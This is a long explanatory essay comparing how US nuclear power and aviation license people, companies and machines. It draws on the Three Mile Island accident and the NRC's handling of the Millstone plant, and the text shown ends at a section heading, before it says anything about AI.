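# Licensing people, organizations and machines in nuclear power and aviation, and what it suggests for AI

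## The licenses that nuclear power and aviation require of people, companies and machines

Nuclear power and aviation are among the most heavily licensed industries in the United States. In both, a license is a regulator's permission to do something that federal law otherwise forbids, such as running a reactor or carrying paying passengers by air. The regulator grants it to applicants who meet its conditions. Most licenses in aviation law are called certificates, but they have the same effect.

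Nuclear power and aviation both use three layers of licensing, which cover people (such as pilots), organizations (such as airlines) and artifacts, meaning machines or their designs (such as a model of airliner). The two industries set the boundaries between these layers differently. People who want governments to license artificial intelligence often cite reactors and airliners as precedents, but that doesn't specify which layer they would copy.

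The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the companies that own them and the people who operate them. Its powers come mainly from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the equivalent work for aviation, but over a wider range of activities. *Continued Operational Safety*, a one-page chart of the FAA's duties, covers the approval of designs, factories, airlines and repair shops, and the certification of pilots, mechanics, repairmen and dispatchers. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates aviation accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. The NTSB issues no licenses, although it hears appeals from people and companies whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked. Nuclear power has no such outside investigator, so when something goes wrong at a plant, the NRC investigates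 a plant that it licensed itself.

### One license for the plant and its owner

A company that wants to build a power reactor can take the older route, under Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). It applies for a construction permit while much of the design is still preliminary, builds the plant, and goes back to the NRC for an operating license before starting up. It can spend billions of dollars before the second review.

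Part 52 lets companies avoid that. A reactor vendor can ask the NRC for a design certification, which the NRC adopts as a regulation. Any number of companies can then cite it. The company that will run the plant applies for a combined license to build and operate it. The NRC issues this license before the main construction starts and attaches acceptance criteria, the results that inspections and tests of the finished plant must show. The plant may run once the NRC finds that it meets them.

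NRC's *Continuation of license* limits an operating license to 40 years. A combined license also lasts at most 40 years, but under NRC's *Duration of combined license* the term starts only when the NRC finds that the acceptance criteria are met, so the years of construction do not count. NRC's *Issuance of a renewed license* allows a renewal to add up to 20 years.

A reactor's operating license names both the plant and the utility, the company that holds the license and runs the plant. There is no separate license to be a utility. Before issuing an operating license, the NRC must find that the company is technically qualified and that the plant is safe to run. The company cannot sell the plant unless the NRC consents to the license transfer. If the NRC loses confidence in a utility's managers, its main recourse is to act on the license of the reactor they run.

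Some of these terms may soon change. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to speed up licensing and rewrite its rules. The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final in October 2026. It lets applicants support a commercial application with test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, though the NRC still evaluates the commercial plant independently (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). Larger changes are only proposals so far. One from July, which the NRC (2026) called its most comprehensive in decades, would lengthen license renewals. Another, which gHale (2026) summarized in September in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, would remove the expiry date from standard design approvals (a lesser form of approval than certification)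 and loosen the rules for licensing control-room staff. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final versions for February and March 2027, so the older terms still apply.

The NRC published a newer route, Part 53, as a final rule in March 2026. It wrote Part 53 for reactors of any type because Part 50 is designed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and other designs needed exemptions.

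### The few people at a plant who need a license

The NRC licenses individuals as either reactor operators, who work the controls, or senior reactor operators, who direct the operators and may also work the controls. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, the legal basis is section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act, and the detailed rules are in 10 CFR Part 55.

Whether someone at a nuclear plant needs an operator's license depends on the definition of "controls". *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations), defines them as the mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. A person who neither moves those mechanisms nor directs those who do needs no license. The engineer who checks the calculations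 for a cooling pump, the mechanic who rebuilds the pump, the plant manager and the chief executive therefore don't need one. Even a worker who loads fuel into the reactor vessel doesn't need one, as long as a licensed senior operator is present and directing. The utility is responsible for all these people under its own license.

An applicant for an operator's license needs the support of a future employer. The employer must ask the NRC in writing to examine the applicant, show that it needs another operator, and certify the applicant's health and completion of its training. The applicant then takes a written examination and an operating test. Utilities draft about nine in ten of these examinations for the NRC's approval, and NRC examiners give all the operating tests.

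To keep the license active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction, and the utility must certify the result, before the operator returns to the controls. The license expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the utility or the utility decides that the operator no longer needs it. The NRC can also revoke or suspend it for reasons such as a false statement in the application, a willful violation of the rules, or any conduct that it judges a hazard to the plant.

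(A trap for anyone who goes on to read the regulations: in Part 55 the word "licensee" means the individual operator, and the company is the "facility licensee". In most other NRC documents "licensee" means the company.)

### Separate certificates for the design, the factory and the aircraft

Aircraft licensing is older than nuclear licensing. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) traces it to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The first aircraft to get a certificate was the Buhl Airster, an open-cockpit biplane, in March 1927. The current legal authority for licensing is in Title 49 of the United States Code, and the detailed rules are in Title 14 of the CFR.

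An airliner needs approval at several stages. The type certificate covers the design, which includes the drawings, the specifications, and the materials and processes that give the structure its strength. The designer submits these with test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the design meets the airworthiness standards, or makes up for any shortfall in an equivalent way, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Under eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, "any interested person" may apply, so the United States has no license for being an aircraft designer, just as it has none for being a utility. The FAA scrutinizes the firm mostly through its design.

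According to FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits a manufacturer's organization, facility and quality system before allowing series production of an approved design, and the manufacturer cannot transfer the resulting certificate to anyone else. This may be best described as a license for an organization, even though it concerns a machine. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which attests that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get one for each aircraft without proving this again.

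The FAA continues to oversee aircraft after delivery. If an unsafe condition turns up, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair, modify or stop flying the affected aircraft. In 1998 the FAA department in charge of aircraft ranked this oversight above issuing new certificates because it judged that oversight had the greatest immediate effect on safety.

### Airlines, repair stations and the people who work for them

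An airline needs an air carrier certificate under 14 CFR Part 119, even if its aircraft are already certified. eCFR's *Part 119—Certification* applies to anyone who operates civil aircraft as an air carrier. Airlines with larger aircraft must follow the operating rules in Part 121, while commuter and on-demand flights fall under Part 135. A repair station, a company that maintains aircraft or parts for others, gets its certificate under Part 145. FAA's *Licenses & Certificates* also has entries for pilot schools, mechanic schools and airports.

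Because these certificates are separate, the FAA can ground one airline while leaving its aircraft free to fly for another, or ground one aircraft model while leaving the airlines that own it in business. The NRC cannot act against a plant and its utility separately, since an order suspending an operating license stops both.

Companies carry most of the legal duty, as the Supreme Court explained in 1984 when it ruled that people could not sue the FAA for certifying aircraft negligently. In the Court's account, the manufacturer and the operator must make sure that an aircraft conforms to the rules, and the FAA polices their compliance. The FAA's own duty is "to promote safety in air transportation, not to ensure it". According to the National Research Council, an airline stays fully responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft even if it leases them or sends them to outside contractors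 for maintenance.

Individuals in aviation also need certificates, and there are more kinds than in nuclear power. Pilots get theirs under Part 61. eCFR's *Part 65—Certification* covers "airmen other than flight crewmembers", including mechanics, repairmen and dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and monitor an airline's flights from the ground and share responsibility for them with the captain. Repairmen do maintenance, as mechanics do, but only the job their employer recommended them for.

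| License | Layer | Who needs it | Issuer and rules | How long it lasts | How the holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Artifact and organization | Company building a reactor by the older route | NRC, 10 CFR Part 50 | The construction period | Suspension or revocation |
| Operating license | Artifact and organization | Utility running that reactor | NRC, 10 CFR Part 50 | Up to 40 years; renewals of up to 20 more | Expiry, suspension or revocation |
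| Combined license | Artifact and organization | Utility building and running a reactor under one license | NRC, 10 CFR Part 52 | Up to 40 years from the finding on acceptance criteria; renewable | Expiry, suspension or revocation |
| Design certification | Artifact | Optional; reactor vendors seek it | NRC, 10 CFR Part 52 | Fixed term, renewable | Expiry, or a change of the rule |
| Operator or senior operator license | Person | Anyone who works a reactor's controls or directs those who do | NRC, 10 CFR Part 55 | Six years, renewable | Expiry, end of the job, the utility's decision, suspension or revocation |
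| Type certificate | Artifact | Designer of an aircraft, engine or propeller | FAA, 14 CFR Part 21 | No fixed term | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Production certificate | Organization | Manufacturer building copies of an approved design | FAA, 14 CFR Part 21 | No fixed term | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Airworthiness certificate | Artifact | Each aircraft | FAA, 14 CFR Part 21 | As long as the owner keeps up required maintenance and US registration | A lapse in either, suspension or revocation |
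| Air carrier certificate | Organization | Airline | FAA, 14 CFR Part 119 | No fixed term | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Repair station certificate | Organization | Company operating as a repair station | FAA, 14 CFR Part 145 | No fixed term for stations in the United States | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Pilot certificate | Person | Pilot | FAA, 14 CFR Part 61 | No expiry date | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
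| Mechanic certificate | Person | Mechanic who approves work on aircraft | FAA, 14 CFR Part 65 | No expiry date | Surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Repairman certificate | Person | Employee doing a specified maintenance job without a mechanic certificate | FAA, 14 CFR Part 65 | As long as the job | End of the job, surrender, suspension or revocation |
| Dispatcher certificate | Person | Airline dispatcher | FAA, 14 CFR Part 65 | No expiry date | Surrender, suspension or revocation |

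### What happens when the holder changes jobs

A reactor operator's license is not valid at any other company's plant, and it ends when the operator leaves the utility. At the next plant the operator largely starts again, with a request from the new employer, training in a new control room and a new license. The NRC kept this arrangement when it wrote Part 53. eCFR's *Expiration and renewal of operator and senior operator licenses* sets the same six-year limit and also ends the license when the operator leaves the job.

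A pilot who moves from one airline to another keeps the same certificate. Under eCFR's *Duration of pilot and instructor certificates and privileges*, a pilot certificate has no expiry date and stays valid unless the pilot surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. To use it, the pilot also needs a current medical certificate and recent practice. Flight instructors used to renew their certificates every two years, but new instructor certificates have had no expiry date since December 2024. Mechanics and dispatchers hold their certificates on the same terms.

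The difference has a reasonable engineering basis. Reactor control rooms vary from plant to plant, and an operator trains and takes the test on a simulator of one of them, whereas two airliners of the same type are much alike whoever owns them. A pilot who changes airlines must still complete the new airline's own FAA-approved training before flying for it. Both industries therefore check whether a person can do the job at a particular employer, but nuclear power makes that check part of the individual's license, while aviation makes it a duty of the airline.

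The repairman certificate is the exception in aviation. ARSA, the trade association of repair stations, points out that repairmen lose it when they leave the employer that recommended them. In March 2021 an FAA advisory committee took on a task from Congress to explore making the certificate portable.

Because the operator's license is tied to the job, it is probably a weaker check on the employer than it first appears. The utility requests the examination and vouches for the training. It can end the license by deciding that it no longer needs the operator. At renewal, the NRC may accept the utility's own certificate as evidence that the operator has worked competently and safely. An operator who quarrels with management over safety therefore risks both the job and the license, while an airline captain would risk only the job. But a utility that has vouched for an operator at every step cannot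 easily blame the government's examiners if that operator performs poorly. Both effects seem plausible, and the regulations alone do not show how large either is.

### Safety load, and three tests for it

The safety load of a layer of licensing (people, companies or machines) is how much accident prevention depends on that layer. A list of licenses doesn't show this, and it need not match the amount of paperwork. For example, a regulator could examine thousands of people every year while almost all accident prevention came from the design of the machine.

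A layer can also contribute more to safety than its license does. Pilots undoubtedly prevent crashes, but it is much harder to show that requiring a government certificate for each pilot prevents additional crashes, because an airline already has to train and check its crews to keep its own certificate.

It is hard to separate how much the licensing of people, companies and machines each contributes to safety, because each depends on the others. According to the National Research Council, one goal of aircraft certification is that a safety-critical system should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any hour of flight. The regulations pursue this goal through inspection, maintenance and operating rules as well as through design and testing, so meeting it depends on a competent airline and competent mechanics as well as on the machine.

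Three tests give some grip on the question, and each has a weakness of its own.

**Which layer failed?** If one layer fails and an accident follows directly, safety depended heavily on that layer, whereas if nothing happens, the other layers were enough to prevent an accident, at least that time. But serious accidents seldom involve a single failure. Suppose that a mechanic fits a valve backwards, the repair station's inspector misses it, and the designer had made a valve that could go in backwards. All the layers have failed, so naming one as the cause is partly a choice about where to stop investigating. Accident files also leave out every accident that a layer prevented.

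**Which layer did the regulator then change?** The answer is evidence of what well-informed people believed needed fixing after an accident, when they had to defend the cost of a new rule to the industry. It is weaker evidence of what actually needed fixing, because regulators use the powers they have and Congress sometimes chooses for them. Cases where the regulator changed a layer other than the one that failed deserve the closest look, since the regulator either saw something that the accident report did not make clear or fixed the wrong thing.

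**What happened to accidents when one layer changed alone?** This question comes closest to an experiment, so an answer to it should outweigh answers to the other two. Such answers are scarce because regulators and companies tend to change training, equipment and management within a few years of a disaster, and nobody can then tell which change made the difference. Severe reactor accidents are also too rare to compare, so studies of nuclear power have to use lesser events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and assume that their frequency tracks the risk of a severe accident. Aviation has many flights and more accidents to compare, but fatal airline crashes are now so rare that a few good or bad years can look like the effect of a rule.

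## Three Mile Island and the licensing of reactor operators

The worst accident at an American commercial power reactor happened on March 28, 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the escaping water, and operators whom the NRC had examined and licensed turned the pumps down. About half of the reactor core melted. The accident is a fairly direct test of operator licensing, since the emergency pumps were working until the operators intervened.

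The utility Metropolitan Edison operated the plant, and Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor. The two operators and two supervisors on shift all held NRC licenses.

### How a stuck valve led to a meltdown

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat from the core to steam generators, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, controls that pressure. The operators also judged how much water the whole system held by the pressurizer's water level, because no instrument measured the depth of water over the core.

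At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The designers had planned for all of this. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core still needed water. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

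The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps began sending roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the pressurizer level rising. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. Within a few minutes they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. But the core was running short of water, even though the pressurizer level made it look as if there was too much. Water elsewhere in the system had started to boil, and the level was rising because the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve.

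The pipe below the relief valve was also hot, and one of the plant's written procedures listed 200°F there as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the heat because a small leak had kept that pipe hot for some time. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no system to separate the important ones from the rest. The crew also found that someone had left two valves shut on the backup supply to the steam generators. The shut valves distracted them but probably contributed little to the core damage.

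After more than an hour, the operators switched off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking from the steam passing through them. At 6:22 a.m. they closed a second valve behind the stuck one, but by then the top of the core had lost its water and was overheating. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material in, and people living nearby received very small doses on average.

### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

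President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have remained a minor incident. The commission counted among these the failures of the designers, the utility and the NRC, not only those of the four men.

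The Kemeny Commission found that the operators turned the incident into a serious accident by cutting back the pumps. It also found that Metropolitan Edison's training met the NRC's standards, and that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations. But the standards were shallow. The NRC required no minimum education, and a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average. The simulator on which the operators had trained could not reproduce the combination they faced that morning, a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure.

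The commission was equally critical of the control room and of Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant. The control room's designers had not planned it for managing an accident, and some of the most useful indicators were on the back of the panel. Metropolitan Edison lacked the knowledge, expertise and staff to run the plant properly.

The most damaging evidence came from an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open there, and the operators had also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was at low power, and the crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned his colleagues in writing that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances. He urged them to send operators clear instructions,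 but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

| Layer | What the commission asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Government-accredited training institutions; a pass in every part of the examination; continued training on simulators | Accreditation by an industry body; a higher pass mark from 1980; requalification run by utilities under NRC inspection |
| Organizations | NRC standards for a utility's management and expertise; an industry program of standards and independent evaluations | The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 |
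| Artifacts | Instruments and control rooms that help operators understand an accident | NRC requirements for a direct indication of valve position, control-room reviews and new safety displays |

The commission also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but the government kept the five.

INPO, a private body that the utilities fund, sends teams to evaluate plants. It also accredits operator training, which the commission had wanted the government to do. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the NRC to set regulations and guidance for training. The NRC at first relied on a policy statement that left the work largely to INPO. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required binding rules, and in 1993 the NRC issued a rule that requires utilities to train nine groups of staff, including mechanics, electricians, chemistry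 technicians and engineers. Most of these workers need no license, so for them the NRC responded to Three Mile Island by regulating their employers.

### How an operator gets a license now

A candidate first needs several years of related experience. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the guidelines for education and experience come from the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which is part of INPO, and an applicant who does not meet them must justify the exception.

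The utility then trains the candidate in the classroom, on a simulator and on the job. It must analyze the work, derive learning objectives from that analysis, test whether trainees have met them, and revise the course based on how its graduates perform. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which operates under INPO, accredits the program, and the NRC monitors the board. Before applying, the trainee must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces its control room. The eCFR text of Part 55 requires that simulator to model the plant's most recent load of fuel.

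The written examination for a reactor operator has 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80 percent. Senior operators answer 25 more, and must score at least 80 percent overall and 70 percent on those 25. The questions sample 14 subjects, including reactor theory, emergency systems, and the thermodynamics from which the crew at Three Mile Island could have recognized that their water was boiling. Senior operators also answer questions on seven more subjects, such as assessing the state of the plant and choosing the right procedure in an emergency.

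The Kemeny Commission demanded that candidates pass every part of the exam, but the current rules only partly require this. A good written paper cannot make up for a failed operating test, but within the written paper only the questions for senior operators have their own minimum score. A reactor operator could in principle do badly on emergency systems and still pass with 80 percent overall.

In the operating test, NRC examiners walk through the plant with the candidate and then watch the candidate handle faults on the simulator. They check whether candidates can interpret alarms and instrument readings and work as part of a control-room team. NRC's manual for examiners, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, requires precise criteria for the most important tasks. For example, it rejects a criterion that tells a candidate to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400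 pounds per square inch, because someone who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. Causing an automatic shutdown that a correct response would have avoided counts as a significant deficiency.

A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail again, and after two years for each later failure. Each time, the utility must describe the extra training and certify that the candidate is ready.

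Licensed operators repeat a requalification program of up to 24 months, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. A physician examines them every two years. To renew the six-year license, operators must show that they have a satisfactory record and have completed the program.

NRC's *Operator Licensing* reports about 3,600 active operators at power reactors and 350 at other reactors, such as research reactors. The 94 operating power reactors average about 38 operators each. An NRC count from July 2015 gave 4,600 for the whole country, so the total has fallen by roughly 14 percent if both counts used the same definition.

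### How much of the license depends on the utility

The utility requests the licensing examination, vouches for the candidate and usually drafts the questions. The NRC's *Final 2025 Supporting Statement 10 CFR Part 55 Operators' Licenses* (2025) commits the agency to writing at least four examinations a year for commercial plants, and utilities prepare the rest. Part 55 also allows a utility to supervise and grade the written examination. After the operator qualifies, the utility writes and gives the requalification examinations.

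An operator moving to a comparable plant can ask the NRC to waive some or all of the examination. The NRC may accept as evidence a certificate from the old employer about past performance and one from the new employer about current ability.

Besides approving the drafts and giving the initial operating tests, the NRC can take over the drafting. It also inspects each requalification program every other year and can test the operators itself if it has doubts. Part 55 forbids applicants, operators and utilities to compromise an examination, intentionally or not. In April 1981, two senior operators at Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 cheated on NRC examinations, and the NRC had to test the plant's operators again. At another plant, Millstone, operator training records were falsified.

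Until March 2022 the NRC gave a separate examination on fundamentals such as reactor theory and thermodynamics. Those questions are now part of each plant's own examination, which the utility usually drafts, so the change moved more of the work to the utilities. NRC staff reviewed the first two years of the new arrangement and planned to keep collecting data through 2027.

Pass rates are a poor guide to whether the examination is strict. The NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* covers only first attempts, for fiscal years 2015 to 2024. Most candidates pass, but a utility that has paid to train its candidates has little reason to put forward anyone it expects to fail. A high pass rate could mean that the utility screens candidates well, that the examination is easy, or both.

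### Weak licensing, or a competent crew set up to fail?

There is a straightforward case that the licensing of people was too weak. The NRC had certified the four license holders, two of them supervisors, as competent to handle emergencies, but they misread the plant's condition for over two hours. They had a procedure that pointed to the open valve, and pressure and temperature readings from which someone who understood boiling could have worked out what was happening.

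A higher pass mark would probably not have changed who was on shift at Three Mile Island, since the plant's candidates were already scoring above average. The examination measured the wrong things. It is also hard to blame the accident on weak individuals, because a different crew at Davis-Besse, a plant run by another utility, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. The two plants had the same reactor designer and the same type of valve, and neither crew's understanding of the pressurizer covered this kind of leak. Four other men with the same training would very likely have produced the same result.

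Management was also partly responsible for the operators ignoring the hot pipe. They discounted it because the plant had been running with a leak, and in 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a federal charge over its leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the NRC, concluded in 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware.

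The second reading fits the evidence better, though licensing was still partly at fault. A personal license is supposed to be an independent check on whether the company has prepared its people, but in 1979 the NRC was checking whether operators had learned what the industry taught, which was wrong. The same thing could still happen, because Part 55 draws examination content partly from the utility's own training objectives. It also draws on reports of incidents at operating plants, the kind of information that did not get from Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island.

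Nuclear safety indicators later improved, but training, management and control rooms all changed within a few years, so the operators' examinations alone can't be credited. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not list Part 55 among the regulations it would amend, but Part 53 already allows some new reactors to run without individually licensed operators.

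## Millstone: a utility barred from restarting its reactors

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, a plant on Long Island Sound in Waterford, Connecticut, through its subsidiary Northeast Nuclear Energy Company. By the end of March 1996 it had shut down all three, and in June the NRC barred it from restarting any of them unless the agency's commissioners voted to allow it. The NRC had concluded that the company did not fix problems it knew about and that its managers did not welcome people who pointed them out, though there had been no accident. One reactor stayed shut for more than two years, another for more than three, and the third never ran again.

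Three Mile Island exposed weak operator licensing. Millstone is a test of the license that a utility holds as an organization.

### The fuel pool and the people who complained

During refueling, workers move used fuel from the reactor into a deep pool of water cooled by pumps. The license documents for Unit 1 treated moving the whole core into the pool as an abnormal event, but the plant did it routinely, which put more heat into the pool than the documents allowed for in normal refueling. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected for years, and in 1995 he and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC. *Time* put the dispute on its cover in March 1996. The NRC (1999) later cited the company for four violations connected with moving fuel into the pool before 1993, but proposed no fine.

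By the time it issued its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the NRC had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against other employees who raised concerns. An NRC review group found in September 1996 that Millstone had not tolerated dissent for at least several years. The company's managers had recognized much of this in their own reports as early as August 1991. In April 1999 the NRC also took action against a former vice president over discrimination against three employees (NRC, 1999).

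Meanwhile, the plants had drifted from the designs the NRC had licensed. At Unit 1, the company had twice rebuilt the fuel pool's racks without drilling half-inch holes in the return pipe to stop it from siphoning water out. It noticed the omission in August 1995, 17 years after the first rebuild. At Unit 2, engineers had used ropes and hoists in a temporary change to a cooling-water tank that had to survive an earthquake. A special inspection by the NRC (1996) found that valves at Unit 2 had gone untested for three years without anyone noticing, and that a procedure had operators install jumper cables in the control room instead of restoring a system to its original design.

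None of these faults hurt anyone, but they undermined the NRC's basis for treating the plant as safe. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a review by congressional auditors, reports that the NRC had no precise definition of a safe plant. It presumed that a plant was safe if it followed the rules and ran within its approved design, and it could no longer presume that at Millstone. The agency's own inspectors at the site had not known how far the plant had drifted. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, said that the agency had given up design inspections too early. The NRC went on to ask the owners of all 110 American power reactors to certify that their plants still matched their designs.

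### How the NRC kept the reactors shut

The company shut down Millstone's Unit 1 in November 1995, Unit 2 in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March, and the NRC then set the conditions for restarting them. The NRC did not have to order the shutdowns. It had ordered a running plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

The NRC's first tool was the watch list, a public list of plants singled out for extra inspection. Senior NRC managers had met twice a year since 1986 to discuss plants in decline, and they could add plants to the list. Category 1 was for plants that had come off the list. Plants in Category 2 could run, but with closer attention from the NRC. Plants in Category 3 had to stay shut until their owners showed they had programs in place to bring substantial improvement. Millstone entered Category 2 in January 1996.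 On June 28 the NRC (1996) moved all three units to Category 3, where they were the only plants in the country, and transferred the restart decision from its staff to the commissioners.

On August 14 the NRC ordered the company to hire an outside contractor to check its repairs, a process called independent corrective action verification. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station*, explained how it worked at Unit 2:

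1. The company reviewed 63 systems against the license documents and listed what was wrong.
2. The NRC approved a contractor, Parsons Power Group, that had no part in the plant's design, and approved its audit plan.
3. The NRC chose which systems Parsons would examine in detail, except for two that it let a Connecticut state advisory council pick from a list.
4. NRC teams inspected Parsons's work, and also inspected a system that Parsons had not examined.

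Parsons's audit showed that the company's own review had missed hundreds of errors, most of them minor. By November 1998 Parsons had filed 811 preliminary discrepancy reports, and the parties had settled 648 of them. The settled reports included 510 real errors that the company had not found in months of looking. Of these errors, 451 were in the lowest grade of significance, and the other 59 were departures from the design or license that did not stop a system from doing its safety job.

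A second order, on October 24, 1996, required the company to write a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns without retaliation. The company also had to hire another independent party to monitor how it carried out the plan.

The fine came late, in December 1997. At $2.1 million, it was the largest the NRC had ever proposed (NRC, 1997), though a fine over Davis-Besse exceeded it in 2005. Of the $2.1 million, $1 million was for failing to correct known problems, $500,000 for inadequate engineering, $500,000 for breaching the operating limits in the license, and $100,000 for lapses in quality assurance. The NRC told the company that the fine might have been higher if the reactors had not been shut for so long.

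Unit 3 was the first to restart. The commissioners voted on June 15, 1998 to let the NRC's chief of staff decide on its restart, and the NRC (1998) gave permission two weeks later. The company had to stop at about 30, 50, 75 and 90 percent of full power and discuss its results with the agency before going higher. Inspectors were in the control room around the clock at key stages. In Unit 3's first five months back in service, operators had to shut it down by hand three times because of faults outside the reactor itself. Travers judged this acceptable and typical after such a long shutdown.

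The NRC (1999) cleared Unit 2 to restart on April 29, 1999, under the same staged plan. A state judge had blocked the restart two days earlier because of a petition about the winter flounder in Niantic Bay, but the reactor started in May.

### New managers, then a new owner

The company recruited Bruce Kenyon from a South Carolina utility in 1996 to run its nuclear business. He brought in managers from three other utilities, one utility for each reactor, to lead the recovery. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team from Virginia Power found ineffective leadership to be the root cause. People disagreed about why it was ineffective. GAO cited an independent audit that blamed managers for cutting costs in the late 1980s, but Kenyon said that Millstone's resources had been in line with the industry's and managers had spent them inefficiently.

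Northeast Utilities decided to close Unit 1 permanently for economic reasons. Connecticut's deregulation law required it to sell its nuclear plants, and in March 2001 Dominion, the parent of Virginia Power, bought Millstone. Dominion later accepted a $288,000 fine because two fuel rods had gone missing from Unit 1's pool, and Northeast Utilities reimbursed it under the terms of the sale (Dominion, 2002).

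The NRC never revoked the licenses, although two campaign groups had asked it to. It refused for the last time in February 2000, in its *Final Director's Decision Pursuant to 10 CFR 2.206*, because the company had satisfied both orders and changed its management, the NRC had checked the changes, and the penalties had been heavy. The decision does not mention that revocation would also have left two repaired reactors with nobody licensed to run them, since one license covers both plant and company.

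### False records for operator candidates

On September 27, 1999, two subsidiaries of Northeast Utilities pleaded guilty in federal court to 25 counts. Six were for violations of the Clean Water Act by the group's service company, including an unpermitted discharge of hydrazine, a toxic chemical. The other 19 were for violations of the Atomic Energy Act by Northeast Nuclear, which admitted giving the NRC false training certificates for prospective reactor operators. According to Associated Press' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*, Northeast Nuclear had faked the qualifications of 19 candidates, apparently one for each count.

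The candidates still had to pass the examination, but an examination tests only part of what an operator needs to know, and the NRC relies on the utility's word that candidates have completed their training. The NRC (1999) dated the false certificates to 1996, the year Millstone went on the watch list. Hubert Miller, head of the agency's northeastern region, said NRC inspectors can look at only a sample of a plant's records, so the agency needs companies to be truthful. A failing company could therefore weaken the licensing of individuals without the examiners noticing. An official of the Environmental Protection Agency credited employees with revealing that the company was breaking the law.

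The two subsidiaries paid $5 million each, about a third of it as donations, and went on probation for three years. EPA's *Compliance Agreement* records that one donation was $1 million for a chair in business ethics at the University of Connecticut.

### The fine and the cost of standing idle

The NRC estimated in the 1990s that a shutdown cost a reactor's owner between $249,000 and $310,000 a day in operating costs and replacement power. The $2.1 million fine therefore equaled the cost of keeping one reactor idle for seven or eight days. Unit 3 was idle for about 27 months and Unit 2 for about 39, which at the same rate would have cost between $500 million and $620 million in total. Nuclear Engineering International reported that bringing the two plants back into line with their documents took about 600 people two years and cost more than $500 million, though the daily figure may already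 include some of that. The $10 million that the company paid under the plea agreements was also small compared with these costs.

The NRC's power over Northeast Utilities thus came almost entirely from its control of the restart. That power is hard to use early, because few officials will recommend a measure that costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars unless the evidence is overwhelming, whereas an inspector can propose a $100,000 fine on modest evidence.

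In 1993, workers at Millstone Unit 2 tried about 30 times over 74 days to seal a leaking valve while the reactor was running. The NRC's senior inspector at the site recommended a shutdown, but regional managers saw no legal basis for one. The repair attempts eventually damaged the valve so badly that the reactor had to shut down anyway, and the NRC fined the company $237,500.

### A slow and subjective watch list

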